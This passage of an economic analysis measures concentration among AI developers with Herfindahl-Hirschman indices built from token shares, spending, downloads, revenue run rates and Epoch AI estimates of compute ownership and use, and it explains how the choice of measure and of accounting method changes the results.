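Another problem with both web visits and surveys is that many people and companies use several models. In an invented example, 60% of companies say they use OpenAI, 50% Anthropic and 40% Google. These figures add up to 150%, and summing their squares without adjustment gives an index of 7,700. Scaling them first to total 100% (40, 33.3 and 26.7%) gives 3,422. Even that is rough, because it treats a company that tried a model once like a company that runs its business on it.

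That is a serious weakness because spending is so unequal. Data from the corporate spending platform Ramp indicate that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses (Fortune, 2026). A survey of a few hundred companies could easily include none of those customers, or a handful whose spending dominates the result.

Investors run some of the best-known surveys of business spending on AI. Menlo Ventures, for example, publishes estimates of developers' shares and has invested in Anthropic. Anyone who uses such a survey in an index should say that an investor produced it, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

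### Two routing platforms

Routing platforms such as OpenRouter have exact records of the traffic they handle. Their main weakness is that their customers are unusual. People who use ChatGPT directly don't go through OpenRouter, and a bank with an Anthropic contract has no reason to. In their download study, described below, Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use because its users and selection of models are limited, and because its figures lean towards models that developers can't easily get elsewhere.

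The customer base is also changing very quickly. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the platform handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, about 46 times as many. Indexes calculated from OpenRouter data for two dates a year apart therefore measure largely different activity, and they could differ even if existing customers' preferences had not changed.

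Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. They use so many tokens partly because the model usually has to process the earlier work again at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each step adds 1,000 tokens, and every request includes everything so far. The model then processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, although the task produced only 50,000 new ones. Token shares therefore mostly reflect which models people choose for long automated tasks.

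Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, whose shares for July 2026 provide a check on Akimitsu's index for the same month. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic had 29.8% of the tokens, DeepSeek about a quarter, OpenAI 12.8% and Google 10.7%. Akimitsu's method of squaring only the named shares gives about 1,790 for Vercel, against 1,149 for OpenRouter. The two results differ by more than 600 points, although both are based on tokens counted in the same month on the same type of service.

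Shares on these platforms can also change within weeks. Google had nearly 40% of Vercel's tokens in April and DeepSeek had less than 1%. By July Google's share had fallen to 11%, less than half of DeepSeek's. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts the combined share of all open-weight models on the gateway at 28.4% of tokens on 24 June and 62% on 22 August. Akimitsu's index is best read as a snapshot, since it covers a single day between those two dates.

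### Tokens and money

A token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another, so shares of tokens and shares of spending can differ widely. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models had 29% of the tokens and just under 4% of the spending, while Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending.

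The table shows the main shares for June and July. Vercel doesn't publish indices, so those in the last row are calculated from its figures. Their ranges cover every possible division of the remaining shares. The ranges for spending also use the combined share of the four largest frontier labs, which was 95% in June and 89% in July. A dash means that Vercel's text doesn't state the share.

| | Tokens, June | Spending, June | Tokens, July | Spending, July |
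|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 61% | 29.8% | 65.1% |
| OpenAI | 10.3% | 16.1% | 12.8% | – |
| Google | 24% | – | 10.7% | – |
| DeepSeek | 22.6% | – | about 25% | – |
| All open-weight developers | 29% | under 4% | 36% | 8.6% |
| HHI | 2,220–2,320 | 4,140–4,330 | 1,790–2,020 | 4,430–4,930 |

In July, the gateway's records showed the equivalent of five or more equal competitors by tokens, but little more than two by spending. Concentration had fallen since June when measured by tokens and risen when measured by spending.

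The spending index is higher than the token index because Anthropic, the developer with the most tokens, also charged the most. In July its average token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from the other developers. If the others' price is 1, Anthropic's 29.8% of tokens is worth 29.8 × 4.4 = 131 and the remaining 70.2% is worth 70.2, so Anthropic's share of spending is 131/(131 + 70.2), or 65%. If the leader in tokens had been the cheapest developer, spending could have been less concentrated than token use.

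Open-weight models have kept gaining since then. In August they had 56% of the gateway's tokens and 14% of its estimated spending (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*), and by October their share of tokens had passed 70% (heise online, 2026, *Vercel-Index*). This may have raised or lowered the token index, depending on how the open-weight share is divided among developers. Four developers with equal shares of that 70% would add 1,225 points to the index, but they would add 2,633 if one had 50% and the other three split the remaining 20% equally.

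Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, so its spending figures overstate the share of any developer that gives large customers big discounts. Its open-weight figures are probably too low, because they cover only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out open-weight models from others, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

Spending is the better basis for questions about prices and profits because it shows where customers' money goes. Tokens are more useful for asking whose models are used most. Akimitsu's index of 1,149 is based on tokens, so it is not evidence that AI revenue is widely spread.

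### Downloads of open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, neither routers nor the developer's financial accounts record that use. Researchers therefore often count downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. The Herfindahl-Hirschman indices calculated from the two largest recent studies of these downloads differ by about a factor of ten.

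*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts at most one download of each model per user per day, which removes many repeated requests by automated software. Some programs also keep fetching old models without using them, so the main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

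They report that in 2021 one index began at around 0.3 and the other at around 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.3 is almost certainly for developers and the 0.6 for countries (about 3,000 and 6,000 points), although the wording suggests the reverse. An index can't be higher than the largest share, and the three biggest developers together had only 40 to 60% of downloads.

Concentration then fell sharply. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in late 2022 led thousands of volunteers to publish their own adaptations. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost most of their share to unaffiliated users and online communities, and later to Chinese companies. The index started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of recent downloads.

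The study also gives the ten largest developers' shares for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. These shares range from 16.4% to 2.2% and total 53.4%. Their squares sum to 463. None of the other developers has more than 2.2%, so together they can add at most 102 points. The index is therefore between 463 and 565, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size.

However, the largest "developer" on that list, with 16.4%, is lmstudio-community, a group that converts other organisations' models into formats that run on ordinary computers. DeepSeek is second with 9.6%. In the extreme case where all of lmstudio-community's models came from DeepSeek, crediting those downloads to DeepSeek would raise the index by 2 × 16.4 × 9.6 = 315 points. Longpre and colleagues recognise this problem and, in some analyses, trace each download back to the original model. Both ways of assigning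 credit are valid, but crediting the original developer seems more informative for questions about dependence on a few developers.

The other study, *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), covers about 1,500 leading open language models and leaves out image generators and other specialised models. In February 2026 people and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times and the next eight organisations' models 71.2 million times in total. Qwen's share among these nine was 68%, and the index was between about 4,800 and 5,700, depending on how the other eight divided the rest. Qwen's February downloads were unusually high because Alibaba released a new series, but Qwen was also ahead of eight rivals combined in December 2025, with 87.5 million downloads against 61.3 million.

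Several choices separate an index of about 500 from one of about 5,000:

- Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including repeated ones from the same user.
- Their comparison covers nine organisations, while Longpre and colleagues include everyone from Google to individual hobbyists.
- Small language models, which are Qwen's strength, attract the most downloads because they are cheap to run and programmers often use them in automated tests.
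- The dates are different, and Qwen grew very quickly between them.

Downloads are also a poor guide to how much people use a model, because a company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers. Lambert and Brand found that DeepSeek led open models on OpenRouter in January 2026 with 31.1% of tokens, followed by the phone maker Xiaomi with 27.2%. Xiaomi's model had come out only the month before and had no comparable presence in the download figures. They say that all their usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That may be true for broad trends such as the rise of Chinese models, but it clearly isn't for individual developers.

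Even the token index for open models is unstable. DeepSeek had 75.6% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, which puts the index at 5,700 or more. In January 2026, the shares of DeepSeek and Xiaomi imply an index between about 1,700 and 2,800. These shares cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so they leave out developers whose use is spread over many smaller models.

A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a rebalancing of "usage share", where the original described a rebalancing of "economic power". The researchers also added a warning against treating shares of downloads as measures of revenue, deployment or commercial value. This caution is justified because most open-weight models are free to download, so even a developer with 68% of downloads may have very little power over prices.

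### Revenue

Measuring shares by revenue avoids the problem of comparing cheap and expensive tokens, and it includes subscriptions and direct contracts that are missing from router data. The usual figure is the run rate, which is a recent period's revenue extrapolated to a full year. Run rates suit fast-growing companies, but the figures being compared need to be from the same date.

In August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, published revenue run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic from nearly the same date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's at over $40 billion and cited a report that Anthropic's had reached $65 billion by the end of July. If these were the only two developers and OpenAI's run rate were exactly $40 billion, Anthropic's share would be 61.9% and OpenAI's 38.1%, for an index of 5,283.

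Eight months earlier, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was ahead. The two companies had a combined run rate of $30 billion, of which Anthropic had $9 billion. Shares of 70% and 30% give an index of 5,800. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. The index fell to 5,000 when the two were level and rose again as Anthropic pulled ahead. By August 2026 it was only about 500 points lower than at the end of 2025, although the leading firm had changed.

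Two firms always produce an index of at least 5,000, so the figure of 5,283 says nothing about how concentrated the whole market is. It only shows how evenly these two companies split their combined revenue. Let d be the number of percentage points by which the larger firm's share exceeds 50. Then

HHI = (50 + d)² + (50 − d)² = 5,000 + 2d²

For Anthropic's 61.9%, d is 11.9 and the second term is 283. Because d is squared, the index barely changes with the two firms' shares when they are close in size. It is therefore a poor measure of the effect of accounting rules, which can strongly affect which firm appears to lead.

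### Sales through partners

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to other developers' models. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on $60 to the developer. The developer can count the full $100 as revenue (gross) or only the $60 it receives (net). Both methods are defensible, because the gross figure better measures customers' demand for the model, while the net figure is closer to the developer's income. But if one developer reports gross revenue and its rival reports net, their revenues aren't directly comparable.

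In late September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave a figure of $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

The effect is easiest to see with Anthropic's revenue held at $65 billion:

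| OpenAI's revenue | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share | Leader | Two-firm HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (net) | 43.5% | 56.5% | Anthropic | 5,085 |
| $70 billion (gross) | 51.9% | 48.1% | OpenAI | 5,007 |

The choice of accounting method changes which company leads but moves the index by only 78 points. The calculation doesn't establish who was ahead in the autumn, because Anthropic's $65 billion figure dates from July and the company was growing quickly. If Anthropic had reached $90 billion by the end of September, it would have led under either method, with an index of 5,408 or 5,078.

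The same problem probably affects the August comparison. OpenAI's figure of just over $40 billion looks like net revenue, since it is close to the later $50 billion. If partner sales added the same proportion in August as in September, OpenAI's gross revenue would have been about $56 billion. Anthropic would still have led with 53.7%, but the index would have been 5,028 instead of 5,283.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues can be compared fairly only if both figures are gross or both are net. In early December, the headline figures were still not on the same basis. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue had not grown in two months, and Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, noted that Anthropic counts its revenue differently.

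Total revenue also combines the consumer and business markets. Individuals and businesses often want different things from a model, so a company can have a large share of one market and a small share of the other. Pooling the two can hide concentration within each, as it can with the layers of the AI industry. Separate figures for consumers and businesses would be more useful than a more exact total.

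### Google and the other developers

The largest gap in the revenue figures is Google's revenue from its Gemini models. Google earns this revenue through cloud contracts, subscriptions and advertising, but doesn't report it separately. The next table therefore combines a range of assumed amounts for Google with the August figures of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

| Google's revenue from Gemini | Largest share | Three-firm HHI |
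|---|---|---|
| $0 | Anthropic, 61.9% | 5,283 |
| $10 billion | Anthropic, 56.5% | 4,480 |
| $20 billion | Anthropic, 52.0% | 3,984 |
| $40 billion | Anthropic, 44.8% | 3,532 |
| $80 billion | Google, 43.2% | 3,572 |

The index falls as Google's share grows from zero, then rises once Google is large enough to dominate the other two firms. The earlier formula for a missing firm gives the index as (1 − u)² × H + u², where H is the index without Google and u is Google's share. The index is lowest when u = H/(1 + H), and its minimum value is also H/(1 + H). With H = 0.5283, that minimum is 0.3457, or 3,457 points. Without a figure for Gemini, the exact level of the three-firm index is uncertain, but it must be above 1,800.

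Other developers could still lower the index. Suppose Google earns $20 billion and the rest of the market consists of many tiny developers, whose squared shares add almost nothing to the index. The index would drop to 1,800 only if those developers together earned about $61 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic. That seems unlikely because open-weight developers, the main low-cost alternative, received only 8.6% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July.

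## Shares of computing power

Revenue figures leave out Gemini, free use and companies' in-house use of their own models. All of these need chips, and most chip sales appear in the accounts of a few public companies. Computing power is therefore easier to estimate across the whole industry than revenue.

Researchers use computing power as a rough proxy for capability. Developers need chips to try out ideas, train models and serve customers, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) attributes much of AI's progress so far to growth in computing power. Developers also spend much of their money on it. According to press figures collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic expected a 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion, of which $6.8 billion, or 70%, reportedly went on cloud computing.

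A developer's share of computing power is only a rough proxy for the capability of its models. A company with many chips can still train mediocre models, and OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, with the other half running its products. Developers also have far more chips than any single model requires.

Epoch AI estimates shares of the world's AI computing power in two datasets. The first covers ownership shares, the part each company owns. The second covers use shares, the part each developer uses for its own work, on chips it owns or rents. OpenAI and Anthropic have large use shares but almost no ownership share.

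Both datasets measure computing power in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022. To convert another chip, Epoch AI divides that chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e.

### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) presented the ownership data in April. They cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. No public register lists who owns these chips, so the Epoch AI documentation describes a chain of estimates:

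1. Estimate how many chips each designer sold, mainly from its reported revenue and average prices.
2. Assign custom chips to the company that designed them. Google gets all of its TPUs and Amazon all of its Trainium chips. Huawei's chips go to Chinese customers as a group.
3. Divide Nvidia's sales among its largest customers, using Nvidia's statements to investors and analysts' estimates.
4. Compare the results with each customer's capital spending and adjust them where they look wrong.
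5. Put everything left over into "other".

Step 3 matters most because Nvidia chips make up most of the world's total. Nvidia's main customers are the hyperscalers, the largest data centre operators, which in these data are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors that about half of its data centre revenue comes from "large cloud providers" or from "hyperscalers". Epoch AI concluded that "large cloud providers" excludes Meta and "hyperscalers" includes it, so "about 50%" can refer to different sets of companies. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of this revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

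Meta's estimate is an example of step 4. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% in 2024. Keeping it at 11% would have implied that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, when Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate.

Shares of revenue also understate how many chips the biggest customers get, because those customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers account for a fraction h of the market and receive a discount d, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10%, they get about 3 to 6% more chips per dollar.

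The evidence is better for two smaller owners. The cloud company CoreWeave has disclosed how many chips it runs and how much power they draw, which gives an estimate of 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates about 550,000 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by adding up the capacity of xAI's data centres in Memphis. The evidence on AMD's customers is much weaker. It comes mostly from one research firm's estimates for 2024, which Epoch AI extended to 2025 with wide margins of error.

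The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the Epoch AI data page. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, or 25% of the world total, and almost 4 million of those were TPUs. The Epoch AI newsletter described the same trend as a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so these shares may be off by a few percentage points.

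### An ownership index

Epoch AI doesn't calculate an HHI. The one below is calculated from its estimates for the end of 2025, with a world total of 20 million H100e sold. The published totals for Google and Meta are 4.98 and 2.31 million. The figures for Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon are derived as follows:

- **Microsoft:** Meta has 1.84 million H100e of Nvidia chips. Scaling this by 21/13, the ratio of their purchases, gives Microsoft 2.97 million. AMD chips add about 0.27 million.
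- **Oracle:** The same method gives 1.15 million.
- **Amazon:** It gets what remains of the hyperscalers' 71%, or about 2.5 million. As a check, its share of Nvidia's sales and the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips it has reported come to about 2.2 million, before counting older custom chips.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.2 | 16 | 256 |
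| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 1.2 | 6 | 36 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Others | 4.4 | 21.9 | 0 to 93 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 1,231 to 1,324 |

The range for the others assumes that none of them owns more than CoreWeave, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the sixth-largest owner. An index of 1,231 to 1,324 is equivalent to about eight owners of equal size.

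The split between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which have a combined share of 34.5%, is the weakest part of this calculation, but it has a limited effect on the result. If none of the three owns more than Google or less than CoreWeave, the index is between about 1,180 and 1,550 for any split.

Concentration has probably risen since early 2024. The hyperscalers contribute 1,205 points to the index in the table. They would have contributed about 950 with the same relative sizes and a combined share of 63%.

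### What five developers run

The ownership index gives little information about the developers themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates the computing power used by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, the name xAI took after SpaceX bought it. Each estimate is a median with a 90% interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the methods. The quality of the evidence behind the estimates varies a lot.

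**OpenAI**'s computing power is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its computing fleet can draw: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix that Nvidia was selling, then divides the power by what each type of chip uses to get 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives a close figure of 1.64 million.

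**Anthropic** has published no such figure, so the estimate starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure from an OpenAI memo to its investors. OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. Anthropic's fleet includes many Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per watt than Nvidia's newer chips. At 865 H100e per megawatt, the estimate is 1.19 million H100e. Two Amazon data centre sites that serve Anthropic probably held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e together, and Anthropic rents a lot of capacity elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible.

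The estimate for **Google DeepMind** requires more guesswork. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owns and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which is about 1.58 million H100e. The true share could easily be a third or two-thirds.

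**Meta** has a similar problem, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram also run on AI chips. The estimate assigns about half of Meta's working chips to its AI lab and adds a small amount of rented capacity, for a total of 996,000.

**SpaceXAI** has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-documented data centres. The announcement gives 615,000 and the documentation gives 635,000. Using the higher figure lowers the index reported below by 8 points.

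### A use index, two ways

Epoch AI gives no HHI for use either. Its September medians give this index among the five developers:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
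| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100 | 2,219 |

The index of 2,219 mostly reflects how many developers Epoch AI chose to cover. The lowest possible score for five developers is 2,000, when all are the same size, so only 219 points come from differences in size. Epoch AI hasn't yet covered Chinese developers, and it knows little about the labs inside Amazon and Microsoft. Adding a sixth developer with computing power equivalent to 500,000 H100 chips would lower the index to 1,954.

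Any combination of fleets inside the five intervals gives an index between about 2,060 and 2,810. The extremes are unlikely because they require several estimates to be wrong in particular directions at once. A more realistic range comes from calculating the index for all 81 combinations of low, median and high values for the four largest fleets, with SpaceXAI kept at its median. Weighting the three values at 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%, a standard shortcut for skewed estimates, gives an average of about 2,300 and a 90% range of roughly 2,150 to 2,550. This method treats the errors as independent, but some are probably shared, such as errors in estimating the delay before Google's and Meta's new chips start working. Shared errors partly cancel when the fleets are converted to shares.

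The second version uses shares of the world total, W, instead of the five developers' combined total, T. This multiplies the five-developer index by (T/W)², as in the earlier formula for a missing firm.

The world's total computing power in operation, W, is hard to estimate because chips don't start working as soon as they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips (H100e) by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take one quarter to start working, or about 12 million if they take two.

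| World total (million H100e) | The five developers' share | World use index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, if every chip sold was running | 31% | 208 | 150–340 |
| 16, after a delay of one quarter | 38% | 325 | 230–540 |
| 12, after a delay of two quarters | 51% | 578 | 420–950 |

The ranges come from the same 81 combinations, with the world total held fixed. The middle row is the most sensible. A longer delay would also shrink the estimates for Google and Meta, so the last row is somewhat too high. All three figures are minimums because they leave out the squared shares of any other users.

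Epoch AI's rougher figures from May give an index of about 2,260 for the same fleets when shares are measured against the five labs' combined computing power, and about 360 when they are measured against the world total. These figures assume 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.0 million for Anthropic, 0.65 million for xAI, 1.9 million for DeepMind and 1.1 million for Meta, with a world total of 16 million. The differences from September reflect revised estimates, not changes in the industry. The largest revision lowered DeepMind's estimate from 1.9 to 1.58 million, which moved it from first place to second. The intervals for the top two labs overlap, so it is uncertain which was ahead.

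The same documentation includes estimates for the end of 2024: 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, about 386,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI. The index among these five is 2,195, almost the same as a year later, so their fleets were about as unequal in size at both dates. But the world's stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, while the five fleets together grew more than fourfold. Their share of all chips sold rose from about 22% to 31%, and the index based on that total doubled, from about 106 to 208. The size of this change is uncertain because Epoch AI calls its guess about DeepMind's 2024 allocation "fairly unprincipled".

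### Who gets credit for a chip

An H100 in a Microsoft data centre that runs an OpenAI model for a bank could reasonably count towards Microsoft's share or OpenAI's. The indices above depend on how such chips are counted.

Rented chips are the largest group. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its successor, for $1.25 billion a month. The deal did not change who owned the chips, but if Anthropic had owned Colossus 1 in December 2025, the five-developer index would have been 2,347 instead of 2,219, because SpaceXAI's fleet would have been much smaller and Anthropic's larger.

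Counting chips by who uses them seems better for comparing what developers can build, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. Ownership matters more when assessing who could eventually refuse to supply whom. A long rental contract weakens the owner's control but doesn't remove it.

A harder case is a developer's model that a cloud company resells through its own service. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, notes that these arrangements are becoming more complicated, since Amazon recently added OpenAI's models and Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude.

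Epoch AI uses each developer's accounts to decide which chips to count towards it. When other companies' services sell Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the computing power and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts those chips towards Anthropic. They probably made up about 10% of its fleet in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to sell OpenAI models, and before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Including them might have increased OpenAI's fleet by up to 25%.

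Counting chips raises the same problem as choosing between gross and net revenue. The index is about 2,330 if both developers' shares include the chips that cloud companies use to host their models, and about 2,230 if neither share does. Leaving these chips out is probably right for measuring research capacity, because a developer can't redirect chips serving a cloud company's customers to train its next model. They should be included when measuring how much of the world's AI work depends on a developer.

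Measuring Google's and Meta's shares also requires deciding how much of each company's computing power to count. Google could move chips from advertising to DeepMind if it thought competing in AI justified it, which is an argument for counting them. But the advertising systems are very profitable, so moving their chips would be costly. Chips promised to outside cloud customers would be even harder to take back.

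The table shows what each rule does to the five-developer index, using Epoch AI's medians.

| Rule | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rule | OpenAI, 28.4% | 2,219 |
| Leave out Claude on cloud services (10% of Anthropic's fleet) | OpenAI, 29.0% | 2,233 |
| Add Google's and Meta's other internal uses, such as advertising | Google, 30.1% | 2,286 |
| Add OpenAI models run by Microsoft (25% of OpenAI's fleet) | OpenAI, 33.2% | 2,331 |
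| Count every working chip that Google and Meta own, plus Meta's rented ones | Google, 39.0% | 2,570 |

The last rule counts some chips twice, since Anthropic rents part of Google's fleet. Even with that rule included, the index varies by about 350 points across the rules, less than the variation due to uncertainty about the fleets. Google's share is much more sensitive, ranging from about 24% to 39%, so the rule for crediting chips matters more for deciding who leads than for the index.

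### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The conversion to H100e is based only on a chip's rated arithmetic speed. That suits training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. When a model is answering requests, the chip often waits for data from memory, so two chips with the same rating can perform very differently. Software also affects performance. Epoch AI warns that an H100e from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than one from a Google TPU, depending on the task.

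Measuring computing power by arithmetic speed alone distorts estimates of its growth. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* listed a new performance index for running models that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit arithmetic.

Errors in chip ratings change the ownership index only if they affect some companies' chips more than others. Google is the obvious example because three-quarters of its computing power comes from TPUs. If TPUs delivered 20% less computing power than their rating, Google's share would drop from 25% to 22% and the index from 1,231 to about 1,140. If they delivered 20% more, the index would be about 1,330.

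Errors in the number of Nvidia chips don't fully cancel either. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's sales at over 13 million H100e. If the true number were 10% lower, Google's share would be a percentage point higher, since most of its chips aren't Nvidia's. The published intervals are also hard to compare. Epoch AI points out that two companies' intervals can overlap even when one almost certainly has more Nvidia chips, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold.

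Smuggling is another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls. Its median estimate for Nvidia chips sold there legally since 2022 is 400,000. The smuggled chips could change China's share greatly, but they hardly affect an index of companies. Nvidia sold them to someone, so they are already in the world total, mostly under "other". They would matter only if a few buyers ended up with most of them, and even a single company with all 1.6 million would own 8% of the total and add 64 points to the index.

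The ownership data exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though both companies make far fewer of these than Google or Amazon do.

### Chips sold, chips running and chips added

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers. The chips then have to reach a data centre with enough power and cooling before anyone can use them. CoreWeave said installation took about three months, and later said it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can make the wait much longer, as in early 2025, when some of Nvidia's new server racks overheated.

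Because owners are growing at different rates, this delay reduces the shares of those that have bought the most chips recently. Google owned 25% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, but its 3.42 million working H100e were about 21% of the 16 million running. The gap is approximate because the two figures don't assume exactly the same delay, but an ownership index that counted only working chips would probably be somewhat lower than 1,231.

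Shares can also be calculated from either the total stock of chips or the chips added in the latest year. The stock determines what a company can do today, while additions give an earlier sign of where shares are heading. Google had 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, about 20% of the world's total. It added 3.6 million in 2025, about 27% of that year's additions, so its share of the stock was rising toward its share of additions.

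For the five developers, the index is 2,219 for the total stock of computing power and 2,249 for the additions, calculated by subtracting each developer's 2024 fleet from its 2025 fleet. The two figures are close because fleets quadrupled in a year, so most of the stock is new.

These figures also go out of date quickly because computing power is growing so fast. The capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that by July 2026 some 60 large data centres had capacity of about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of about 44 million H100e. All the indices here describe the end of 2025, when chip companies had sold less than half that amount.

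### Spending as a check

Data on spending on computing power are more recent and don't depend on counting chips, and they mostly support the trend in the use data. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

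Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined spending rose from 27% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and OpenAI spent $6.8 billion; in 2025 they spent $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. According to the fleet estimates, Anthropic's share of their combined computing power also rose, from 35% at the end of 2024 to 41% a year later. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If OpenAI spent that average amount in the third quarter, Anthropic's share of spending was about 44%.

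The two measures differ more on the size of Anthropic's fleet. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI, but its estimated fleet at the end of the year was 68% as large. Epoch AI suggests several possible reasons. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so the annual bill understates its capacity in December. It also relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's custom chips, which are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Its Trainium2 chips may also deliver less computing power per watt than OpenAI's mix, or the power figure and the cloud bill may use different accounting methods. If Anthropic's fleet had been 42% as large as OpenAI's, the five-developer index would have been about 2,320, roughly 100 points higher than with the median estimate.

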